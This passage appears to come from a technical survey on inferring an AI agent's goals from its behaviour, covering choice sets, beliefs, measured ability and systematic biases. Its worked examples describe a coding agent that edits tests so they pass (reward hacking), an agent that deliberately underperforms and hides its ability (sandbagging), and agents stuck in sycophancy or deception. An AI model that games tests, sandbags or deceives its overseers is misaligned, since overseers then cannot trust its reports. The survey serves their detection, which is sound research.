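Since B3 did the most damage and A2 seemed slightly helpful, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt. The evidence that A2 helps is weak, because its mean regret of −0.04 is well within the margin of error. A better reason to assume a larger set is that it is less likely to leave out the bad options that the agent avoided.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. Their example is a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but lacks the skill, and even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. A robot that compares this attempt with every movement the arm could make will conclude that the person wants to spill coffee.

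They prove that a list with too many options can make the robot certain of the wrong goal, while a list with too few can at worst leave it with no information about the goal. The proof assumes that the person always picks the best available option, that this option is on the robot's list, and that no two options are equally good. A goal then has likelihood 1 if the observed choice is the best on the list for that goal, and 0 otherwise. Adding an option can only rule goals out, possibly including the true one. Removing options other than the observed choice can only make more goals fit, and every goal fits if the observed choice is the only option left.

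This also explains why Jonnavittula and Losey associate long lists with overconfidence, while Freedman and colleagues found underconfidence in A2 and B2. With a finite β, an extra option lowers each goal's likelihood by a different amount, so confidence can rise or fall. The guarantee for short lists also fails. If an agent with the proxy goal fixes the bug, the full list gives a ratio of 0.70 at β = 1, but leaving out the honest report gives 0.57, which is further from the truth.

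The researchers' own method builds a short list of options from the demonstrations by adding versions that are noisier, need fewer joystick inputs or hold the same input for longer. Ten people used it to teach a robot arm three tasks. It recovered their goals more accurately than a method that assumed they could demonstrate anything. But the researchers had designed each task so that nobody could demonstrate the desired movement, the situation in which a long list does worst.

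A long list is therefore safer when the agent is likely to have had the best option, because extra entries then do little harm on average and the length guards against omissions. If the agent may not have had that option, a long list can lead to inferring a goal the agent doesn't have. Researchers still usually take the choice set as given. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, models each step of a demonstration as a choice among all the actions in the environment.

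Neither rule lets the analyst correctly infer the goal of the coding agent that could only edit or delete. A long list with all four options gives a ratio of 3.6 at β = 1, which still wrongly favours the proxy goal. A list containing only the edit gives exactly 1, which avoids a false accusation but would also hide a real proxy goal, and "learning nothing" is a harmful worst case if that goal is dangerous.

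When the analyst is unsure whether the agent had a particular option, they can average over the two possibilities. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent could have fixed the bug, whatever its goal. At β = 1, the average probability of an edit is then 0.18 under the intended goal and 0.67 under the proxy goal, a ratio of 3.8. At β = 3 the ratio is 30. Both ratios are closer to those for an agent that could not fix the bug than to those for an agent that could.

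Past behaviour is only a limited guide to which options an agent had, because agents seldom choose the ones they like least. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person prefers tilting a cup to flipping it over by one unit of reward, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Choice sets can also vary with the agent. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, found that hotel-booking data exaggerate how much people care about price. Many users see only hotels that match their tastes, and then choose the cheapest. Something similar would happen if developers gave one coding agent all the bugs that other agents had failed to fix. That agent would have fewer fixes available and would probably edit more tests. An analyst who used the same choice set for every agent would mistake this for a difference in goals.

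### Near-duplicate options

Even if every listed option was available, the list can lead to wrong inferences when some options are nearly the same. This happens because the Boltzmann model follows Luce's axiom, also called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two.

The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The formula now gives each option a third, so the probability of driving falls from a half to a third. A more sensible prediction is a half for the car and a quarter for each bus. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for text, in which a person guessing somebody's favourite pet can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline".

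*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on people choosing a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good path went left. A separate group of 37 people saw one path on the left and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. The paper's alternative model, LESS, divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options surround it. It predicted 47.5%, which was consistent with the data. The sample is small, and people favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

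The strength of the evidence from an agent's choice depends on how many similar options are on the list. If the list contains many near-duplicates of the choice, each has a low probability under every goal that favours it, so the analyst infers too little from the choice, whereas with few similar options the analyst infers too much. In the coding example, "edit the test" could mean deleting the test, skipping it, loosening its condition or changing the expected output. The table shows what happens if the analyst splits one of the three options into ten equally good variants.

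| Analyst's list | Ratio at β = 1 | Probability of proxy goal | Ratio at β = 3 | Probability of proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per option | 5.2 | 21% | 212 | 92% |
| Ten ways to edit the test | 1.8 | 9% | 39 | 67% |
| Ten ways to fix the bug | 7.0 | 27% | 369 | 95% |
| Ten ways to report failure | 10.6 | 36% | 299 | 94% |

At β = 1, the ratio can change almost sixfold depending on how the analyst divides up the options, even though the agent and its behaviour stay the same. With enough kinds of edit on the list, the ratio approaches 1 and hides the proxy goal. LESS would give each of ten identical edits a tenth of the weight, which would restore the ratio of 5.2.

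Merging duplicates is not always right. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, whichever of LESS and the Boltzmann formula had generated the behaviour was better at inferring goals from it. Whether to merge depends on where the agent's randomness comes in. If an agent first decides to tamper with a test and then picks a method, the number of methods doesn't affect how likely it is to tamper. But if it slips while typing commands, and nine of the ten commands it might type by accident would damage the test, the number of damaging commands does make damage more likely.

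### Agents that write text or code

A coding agent could write too many different programs and messages for anyone to list, so the analyst has to work with a sample, and the result can depend on which alternatives are in it. Bobu and colleagues saw this with a robot arm, which also has too many possible movements to list. They inferred goals from the same demonstration using ten different random samples of alternative movements. In a task where the arm had to keep coffee away from a laptop, the Boltzmann formula gave less consistent answers than LESS with samples of up to 100 movements. The difference disappeared at 300 movements. When they pooled the demonstrations of 12 people, the Boltzmann formula was more consistent than LESS in small samples.

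Duplicates in text can reverse an inferred preference. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on choices among four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers, the model learned to score GPT-3.5's higher. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the GPT-4 style and choose evenly among its three answers. Each of those answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%, and the formula assigns the highest value to the most frequent choice.

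Comparing answers in pairs reduces this problem but does not remove it when people disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explain that the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers, so adding near-copies can change the ranking. They simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance in descriptions of Paris. Romance had the highest learned reward at first, but art did after they added near-copies of some answers. Giving less weight to answers that resemble others kept the rewards roughly stable. They designed the example to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in real data.

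Procaccia and colleagues also suggest grouping similar answers first and treating each group as one option. *SENECA* (2026) groups two answers together if a language model judges that each implies the other. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) converts answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Both papers are about uncertainty in a model's answers, not about its goals. Similar wording is a poor guide to goals, because the same change to a test can correct a faulty test or conceal a bug, depending on the code it checks. An analyst should instead group actions by the effects whose value differs between the candidate goals.

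Gelpí and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to list the agent's options. In their scenario, Carol is planning a birthday meal for her colleague Alice and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes and six possible actions on each occasion, and estimated how likely each action was under each hypothesis. On three occasions, illness or a lack of choice kept Alice from the food she liked. The method still gave 37% probability to two of her true preferences, compared with 5% when GPT-4o estimated her preferences directly. The direct estimate wrongly gave 62% to a liking for plain or comfort food.

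This is one invented scenario, and the method can spread weight too evenly across the six actions. Alice's actual choice may not be among them, so the method weights each action by the exponential of its similarity to what she did. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the weights are fairly similar. If one action matches at 0.9 and the other five at 0.3, the closest match gets only 27% of the weight, and most of the evidence comes from things Alice didn't do.

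An analyst can also avoid a list by comparing the agent with a reference model. Xu and colleagues describe the usual training objective for language models, which rewards high-scoring text but penalises departures from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each text's original probability by an exponential of its reward. An analyst can use the same form, weighting each kind of action by how often a reference model takes it. Counting ten wordings of an edit as separate options then makes no difference, because their frequencies add up to the frequency of that edit.

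Suppose a reference model attempts the same task 100 times, fixing the bug in 60 runs, reporting failure in 38 and editing the test in two. At β = 1, an edit by the agent then has a likelihood ratio of 8.2 and raises the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to 30%. If the reference model had instead edited the test in 90 runs and fixed the bug in ten, the ratio would be only 1.6. This method can therefore miss a goal that the agent shares with the reference model.

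## Allowing for what the agent could do and what it believed

An analyst who has the right choice set must still assign a value to each option. In the Boltzmann formula, these values should be what the agent expected from each option, given its beliefs about the situation and the plans it could compute and carry out. Analysts often calculate Q-values from the facts as they know them and assume flawless planning. If the agent was mistaken or less capable than that, they can wrongly attribute the resulting behaviour to a different goal.

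### An agent that thinks the test is wrong

Suppose the coding agent wants working software but wrongly believes that the test is faulty. It then expects correcting the test to help deliver working software, so under the intended goal an edit has a utility of 2, the same as a fix. At β = 1, an agent with this goal edits the test with probability e² / (2e² + e) = 0.42, up from 0.09. The probability under the proxy goal is still 0.47, because that goal rewards passing tests whether or not they are correct. The likelihood ratio falls from 5.2 to 1.1, so observing one edit raises the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to 5.5% instead of 21%.

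Usually the analyst doesn't know what the agent believed and has to infer it along with the goal. If beliefs don't depend on goals, the rule for a single action is

P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(action | goal, belief)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general version for a series of actions during which beliefs can change. The paper's calculations use a simpler version, in which the agent always knows the state of its environment.

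Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of wrongly believing the test is faulty, whatever its goal. At β = 3, one edit then raises the probability of the proxy goal to 34%, rather than 92%. The intended goal combined with the false belief has a probability of 63%, and the intended goal combined with a random slip has only 3%. As β rises, the likelihood ratio levels off at about 10, which is 1 divided by the probability of the false belief.

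An analyst who too readily assumes the agent had a false belief will miss real goals. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1 per edit, ten edits raise the probability of the proxy goal to only 13%. Almost any action makes sense under some belief, so the analyst needs evidence from outside the incident about what the agent believed.

### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate people's beliefs by watching them perform tasks whose rewards the analyst already knows. Their method assumes that each person is a maximum-causal-entropy agent who plans using their own beliefs about what each action does, and it looks for the beliefs that make the person's choices most probable. The analyst then infers unknown goals using those beliefs instead of the actions' real effects.

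One known task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs about what their actions do. If they steer towards a single target, the belief that every action leads straight to it would explain anything they did. Using several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs to confusions between real actions, such as thinking that one button does what another does.

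They tested the method in a simulated grid world on agents that planned well but had badly wrong beliefs about what their actions would do. Standard IRL failed to recover these agents' rewards, but the same algorithm recovered them accurately when it used the inferred beliefs. A method that tried to infer rewards and beliefs together did better than random, but much worse than the two-step method.

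Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft. The beliefs that best fit their play described a slower game than the real one. The researchers used these beliefs to translate each player's inputs into actions that would have the effect the player expected. With this assistance, players landed more often and crashed less. This is only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, since nobody can check them against the players' real ones. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which alone may have made the game easier.

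Like calibrating β, this method needs tasks on which the analyst knows the agent's goal. For the coding agent, the analyst could instead mix sound and faulty tests and ask the agent which are faulty, but an agent that wants an excuse to edit tests could lie. Researchers have also decoded a language model's beliefs in a simple grid world, which doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

### Agents that are still learning

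An agent's beliefs about what is good for it can change while the analyst is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of learner and an observer who sees the learner's actions but not its rewards.

The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero over time. An observer can learn which action such an agent considers best, but isn't guaranteed to learn anything more. The proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This is optimal if that action is worth 1 and the others 0, but also if all actions are equally good, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, an observer who sees a coding agent always fix the bug can't tell whether it considers a faked test worthless or almost as good as a fix.

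The second is a Boltzmann-rational learner, whose value estimates gradually approach the true values. The observer can invert the Boltzmann formula to estimate differences in value from how often the agent takes each action. The agent's early mistakes distort the observer's estimates, but this effect fades over time.

For example, suppose that β is 1 and the coding agent has the intended goal but at first overrates test edits. It fixes ten bugs and edits ten tests in its first 20 sessions, then behaves as the formula predicts. After 100 sessions, it has made about 63 fixes and 17 edits. The estimated gap between a fix and an edit is log(63/17) = 1.3, although the real gap is 2. After 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 1.9.

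Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's total error for this method. The bound holds only if β is known and the observer has seen every action at least once. It is weakest when the agent takes some actions very rarely, which is a serious limitation for safety because the actions that matter most may be rare.

### False beliefs that experience does not correct

Some learners never reach the truth because their actions determine what they observe. An agent's *world model* is its internal account of how its actions lead to outcomes. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that a wrong world model can make sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and deception an agent's best response to its own experience.

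In their model of sycophancy, the agent wants approval and can either agree with a mistaken user or honestly correct them. Its world model contains a single number, θ. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which users like both. If the agent agrees in a fraction π of conversations, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

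θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H),

where p_S and p_H are the real approval rates for sycophancy and honesty.

Suppose honesty wins approval 80% of the time and agreement wins it 60% of the time. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. An agent that is always honest arrives at θ = 0.2 and stays honest. The tipping point is agreement in 75% of conversations. With a correct world model, the agent would be honest whenever honesty won more approval. With this model, honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5, but not otherwise.

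An analyst who used the real approval rates would calculate that an approval-seeking agent should be honest. Seeing the agent agree every time, the analyst could wrongly infer that it values agreement for its own sake.

The trap depends on the agent almost always doing what it thinks best. If it follows the Boltzmann formula instead, some of its answers will be honest by chance, and the approval they receive will lower θ. With the approval rates above, an agent that starts out always agreeing stays close to that behaviour at β = 20, but at β = 10 it ends up almost always honest.

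In their model, whether an agent deceives depends on its beliefs about the risk of getting caught. For example, let successful deception be worth 2 to the agent, honesty 1 and getting caught −2. Deception is then the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. Suppose the real chance is 40%, but the agent's world model allows for at most 20%. Even after many failures, its best-fitting estimate is 20%, so it values deception at 1.2 and continues to deceive.

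Xu, Qu and colleagues also ran behavioural experiments on six families of language models and report that the results matched the predicted regions of safe and unsafe behaviour. This is limited evidence about the cause, since other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. A wrong world model also does not account for all of the misbehaviour in their theory. The agent in the first example wants approval rather than truth, and the agent in the second prefers undetected deception to honesty. Correcting the agents' beliefs would make both honest in these environments, but they would still have goals their developers did not intend.

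### The limits of predicting an agent from its behaviour

An analyst can know an agent's goal and still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much an analyst can learn from observed behaviour when the agent's world model is unknown. They assume that the agent takes the best action according to its world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where the analyst observed the agent.

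In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is in a certain range for 40% of patients, and treatment 1 works for all of these patients while treatment 0 works for half of them. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that puts everybody's blood pressure in the range.

The data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure changed. Treatment 1 could work for anything from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anything from 20% to 80%. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0 or up to 40 points worse, and its past behaviour is compatible with both beliefs. If it chooses treatment 0 for the new patients and most of them do badly, an analyst could easily suspect that it had a different goal when only its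 world model was wrong.

The analyst can rule out an action only if the new situation was common enough in the old data. With the same success rates, the analyst could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the original patients had blood pressure in the range. Observations from several environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent learns that something has changed without learning how, the analyst cannot use past behaviour to rule out any action.

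Bellot and colleagues also show that an analyst cannot tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Most of their results assume that the analyst can observe the agent's utility, but they also consider an agent that pursues a proxy for that utility. The analyst can still make some predictions if it is known how closely the proxy and the utility are related. Without any knowledge of that relationship, the analyst cannot rule out any action in a new environment.

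### Plans the agent could not compute

An agent with accurate beliefs can still fail to work out what follows from them. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. Under Q-values that assume perfect planning, opening that door is a mistake for an agent that wants the blue gem, even though it opened the door to get the gem.

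In one alternative to the Boltzmann model, the agent has a limited search budget. It explores possible future states until the budget runs out, carries out a partial plan that leads to a promising state, and then plans again. The model applies the exponential formula to the search, so the agent is more likely to explore states with a lower estimated total cost next. The agent then follows its plan without random slips, so a few actions can be strong evidence of which plan it has. For instance, if it turns back to fetch another key, it has probably made a new plan that needs the key. If the model instead put Boltzmann noise in the agent's actions, turning back would be fairly likely under any goal, and so would be weaker evidence.

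The researchers asked eight people to judge the agent's goal on ten recorded paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The planning model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, against 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. The models were closer in accuracy. Three quarters of the way through the maze paths, the planning model typically gave the true goal a probability of 0.61, and the best Boltzmann baseline gave it 0.42. But the baseline ranked the true goal first more often, in 80% of cases against 74% for the planning model.

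Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had used their own planning model to generate the inefficient paths in this comparison, which gave the model an advantage. In a fairer test with paths from five people, the model ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in a word-building puzzle. These results suggest that limited planning is a useful explanation of failure even when the analyst doesn't know exactly how the agent plans.

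### Measuring what the agent can do

To tell inability from unwillingness, the analyst needs a separate measure of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses its abilities towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

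All three scores are averages. A result of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 means it does no better than random choice.

The researchers tested eight language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In the second, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupted it. The fourth task combined all of these demands.

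They estimated the best achievable score by testing each ability separately. For the two-block tower, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew errors from this record, added them to the real heights, and picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully in the full task as it did in the separate test.

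The models were three versions of Gemini, three of GPT, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku, all from early 2025 or before. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and encouragement in the instructions only partly improved performance. Tests on the Gemini models showed that longer conversations did not explain most of the shortfall.

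A low score does not show why an agent did less than it could. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. The method assumes that the model knows how to combine the subtasks and tries at least as hard on them as on the full task.

An analyst who overestimates an agent's ability can mistake inability for a different goal. Suppose the coding agent works on a project whose tests it cannot edit, so it can only attempt a fix or stop and report failure. Under the intended goal, a successful fix is worth 2, a report 1 and a failed attempt 0. The agent can fix 20% of these bugs, so an attempt is worth 0.4 on average. At β = 3, the agent reports failure 86% of the time. An analyst who thinks it can fix 90% of them values an attempt at 1.8 and expects a report 8% of the time.

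The analyst also considers the goal of saving effort, under which a report is worth 1 and an attempt 0. An agent with this goal would report failure 95% of the time. The analyst therefore calculates a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favour of saving effort for each report, when the correct ratio is 1.1. After three reports, the analyst has raised the probability of this goal, which the agent does not have, from 5% to 99%. With the right estimate of the agent's ability, it would be 7%.

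Underrating ability has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent can fix 18 of 20 bugs but deliberately fails on half of those, so it fixes nine. If it also held back when the analyst tested its ability, the analyst may believe that it can fix only nine. With a random score of zero, its goal-directedness then appears to be 9/9 = 1 instead of 9/18 = 0.5, and the 11 failures look like ordinary errors.

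The likelihoods are just as misleading. Suppose an analyst is comparing full effort with holding back on half of the bugs the agent could fix. If the analyst assumes an ability of 45%, the record is 12 times as probable under full effort, whereas with the correct ability of 90% it is about 270,000 times as probable under holding back.

A score above 1 can reveal this mistake. If the same agent later fixes 16 of 20 bugs, its score is 0.8 / 0.45 = 1.8. An agent cannot do better on average than its abilities allow, so unless the high score is due to chance, the analyst must have underrated those abilities. A low score does not reveal overrated abilities in the same way, because an unwilling agent would also score low.

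## Allowing for systematic biases

An analyst can list the right options, know what the agent believed and measure its abilities correctly, and still infer the wrong goal if the agent keeps departing from its best action in the same direction. The inverse temperature β in the Boltzmann formula describes noise, meaning slips that are independent of one another, spread over all the options and rarer the worse they are. A systematic bias does not average out, because it recurs in one direction.

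Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32. The variance in its errors fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same. They equate bias-dominated failures with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a habit or a lasting false belief also moves a model's average answer away from the correct one.

### Ten edits with one cause

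Suppose the coding agent's habit of editing tests affects every session of a certain kind, not just half of its sessions. The agent still has the intended goal, but at β = 1 ten edits multiply the odds of the proxy goal by about 14.5 million. That turns a 5% prior into odds of about 760,000 to 1, even though all ten edits have the same cause.

The habit can mislead the analyst even if it operates in far fewer than half of the sessions. Suppose that the agent otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula with the intended goal. A session without the habit multiplies the odds of the proxy goal by 0.66 on average, and a session with it multiplies them by 5.2. The two effects balance when the habit operates in about 20% of sessions. As data accumulate, the analyst settles on the intended goal if the rate is below that threshold, but becomes nearly certain of the proxy goal if it is above. The habit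 is more misleading in an agent that is otherwise more reliable. If β is 3 for both the agent and the analyst's model, the threshold falls to 13%, because the analyst then treats each edit as much stronger evidence.

Bayes' rule eventually puts nearly all the probability on the candidate that predicts the behaviour best, even if every candidate predicts it badly. More sessions won't correct the error unless the analyst includes the habit among the possible explanations.

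### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Adding a bias to the model requires a mathematical description of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, which is the recursion for Q-values rewritten in terms of V, the Q-value of the best action in a situation:

V(s) = max over a of the expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

An optimal agent calculates these values correctly and acts on them. Chan and colleagues represent each bias as a change to one part of the equation.

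| Bias | Change to the equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Lower γ, or plan only h steps ahead | The agent neglects later rewards |
| Optimism | Multiply each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescale | At high ω, the agent expects the best outcome; at negative ω, it is a pessimist |
| Illusion of control | Raise each outcome's probability to the power n, then rescale | At high n, the agent treats the likeliest outcome as certain |
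| Loss aversion | Replace a gain r with log(1 + r), and a loss of size r with −c × log(1 + r) | At high c, the agent mainly avoids losses |

For example, an optimist with ω = 1 treats an even chance of winning 2 or nothing as an 88% chance of winning 2. This agent values the gamble at 1.76 and prefers it to a certain 1.5. An analyst who doesn't know about the optimism values the gamble at 1 and could conclude that the agent enjoys risk.

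### Worse than no inference

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of such biases on simulated agents, because with real people they could not have checked the inferred rewards against the true ones. They generated 20 small random worlds with ten states and two actions, in which each action could lead to either of two states. They calculated an exact probability for each of 64 possible reward functions from sequences of 3, 15 or 30 actions. They measured error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. Ignoring the behaviour and treating all 64 as equally likely would give a log loss of log 64, or 4.16.

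When the agent had a bias and the analyst assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10, the inference could be worse than keeping the prior. In the example of the coding agent with a habit, the analyst initially gives the agent's real goal a probability of 95%, for a log loss of 0.05. After ten habitual edits, the loss is 13.5.

In a second test, the agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. In one case, a short-sighted agent that planned at most four steps ahead went to the poorer reward because the better one was beyond that range. A Boltzmann-rational agent would be likely to do this only if the poorer reward was worth nearly as much as the other, so an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the agent likes the poor outcome. If the rewards are worth 1 and 4, and we treat each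 trip as a single choice between them at β = 1, the model gives the poorer one a 4.7% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% if the rewards were equal. Each trip to the poorer reward therefore multiplies the odds of equal rewards, relative to the true ones, by 10.5, and five trips multiply them by about 130,000.

In the third test, a driving simulation, the Boltzmann assumption also greatly reduced accuracy for short-sighted drivers. But in many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias without knowing its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Modelling myopia as heavy discounting when the agent had a short planning horizon, or the reverse, was also better than leaving myopia out. Some methods try to learn the bias from data instead of assuming its form.

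### Why a known bias can reveal a goal

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased agent can be more informative than an optimal one if the analyst models the bias correctly. In the random worlds, every departure from optimal choice they tried, except loss aversion, had at least one setting that led to better inference than optimal behaviour did. With sequences of 30 actions, a strong optimism bias gave the best results. The comparison does not show that biases usually help, because it used the best setting of each type, and many other settings made inference worse.

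The explanation lies in the *mutual information* between goal and behaviour, which measures how much the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the goal:

I(goal; behaviour) = H(goal) − H(goal | behaviour)

The mutual information between goal and behaviour is H(goal) − H(goal | behaviour), where H(goal) is the entropy of the prior and H(goal | behaviour) is the average entropy that remains after the analyst has seen the behaviour. If the best action is the same under every goal, an optimal agent always takes it, and the mutual information is zero. A bias can make the agent's behaviour depend on its goal, in which case the mutual information is positive.

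In the driving test, for example, a simulated driver had to merge between two cars, and the analyst had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the analyst gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible log 4, or 1.39. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The analyst gained 0.70 nats with a horizon of three, almost exactly the amount expected if the behaviour divides the four weights into two pairs, and 0.56 with a horizon of five, almost exactly the amount expected if it separates one weight from the other three.

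Chan and colleagues prove that ordinary Boltzmann noise can have the same effect. In their example, one action is worth a whole number θ and the other is worth 0. An optimal agent always takes the better action, which reveals nothing about θ. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the worse action 27% of the time if θ is 1, 12% if θ is 2 and 4.7% if θ is 3, so its error rate identifies θ. The proof assumes the analyst knows these rates exactly. For θ = 10, the agent errs about once in 22,000 choices, so an analyst with realistic amounts of data could not tell θ = 10 from θ = 11.

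A bias that does not depend on the goal has no such benefit. If the coding agent habitually edits every test under either goal, an observer who models the habit correctly will leave the probability of the proxy goal at 5%.

### Temptation and procrastination

Two earlier works examined biases in how people weigh the present against the future. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

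They explain such cases with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an agent divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, the agent values $110 tomorrow at $55, so it prefers $100 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and changes its mind when the thirtieth day arrives. A *naive* agent does not foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

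Evans and colleagues infer an agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise level together. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. The model can explain Alice as a naive agent who values the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist temptation. Beth's detour fits a sophisticated agent with similar tastes. It also fits someone who was heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it had closed.

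Evans and colleagues also considered an agent who chose the doughnut shop in two of three episodes. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without this bias inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is compatible with an even split, and people's judgements are only a substitute for knowing the agent's real preference. Still, the result shows that an agent's most frequent choice need not be the one it prefers.

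In a 2017 essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which each day's data can mislead the analyst. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. If she were rational, she would do it on the first day or never, since waiting only leaves her slightly worse off. A hyperbolic discounter can keep putting it off. To illustrate, let k = 1, and suppose that work has a utility of −1 on the day she does it and brings a reward of 2.4 the day after. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her, while working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. She waits, and makes the same calculation the next day. On the last day, she works because the only alternative is to give up the reward.

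Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice's behaviour. After she had waited six days, the model that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the task on the last day, this model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the reward returned almost to its starting value. The other model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

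Predicting behaviour accurately does not guarantee that the inferred goal is correct. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An analyst who thinks this person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

### Language-model biases that look like preferences

These works dealt with people or simulated agents, but since 2025 researchers have also measured biases in language models that an analyst could mistake for preferences. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three language models from that year choose among eight products on a mock shopping page. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and fitted a Boltzmann-type choice model with a separate term for position. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from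 the bottom row to the top row had about as much effect as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move had about as much effect as a 17% price difference.

If the page had always shown the same product at the top, an analyst could have mistaken this bias for a preference for that product. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when they received a text list instead of a page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its bias from the bottom row to the top row, so a correction that worked for the old version would have increased the error for the new one.

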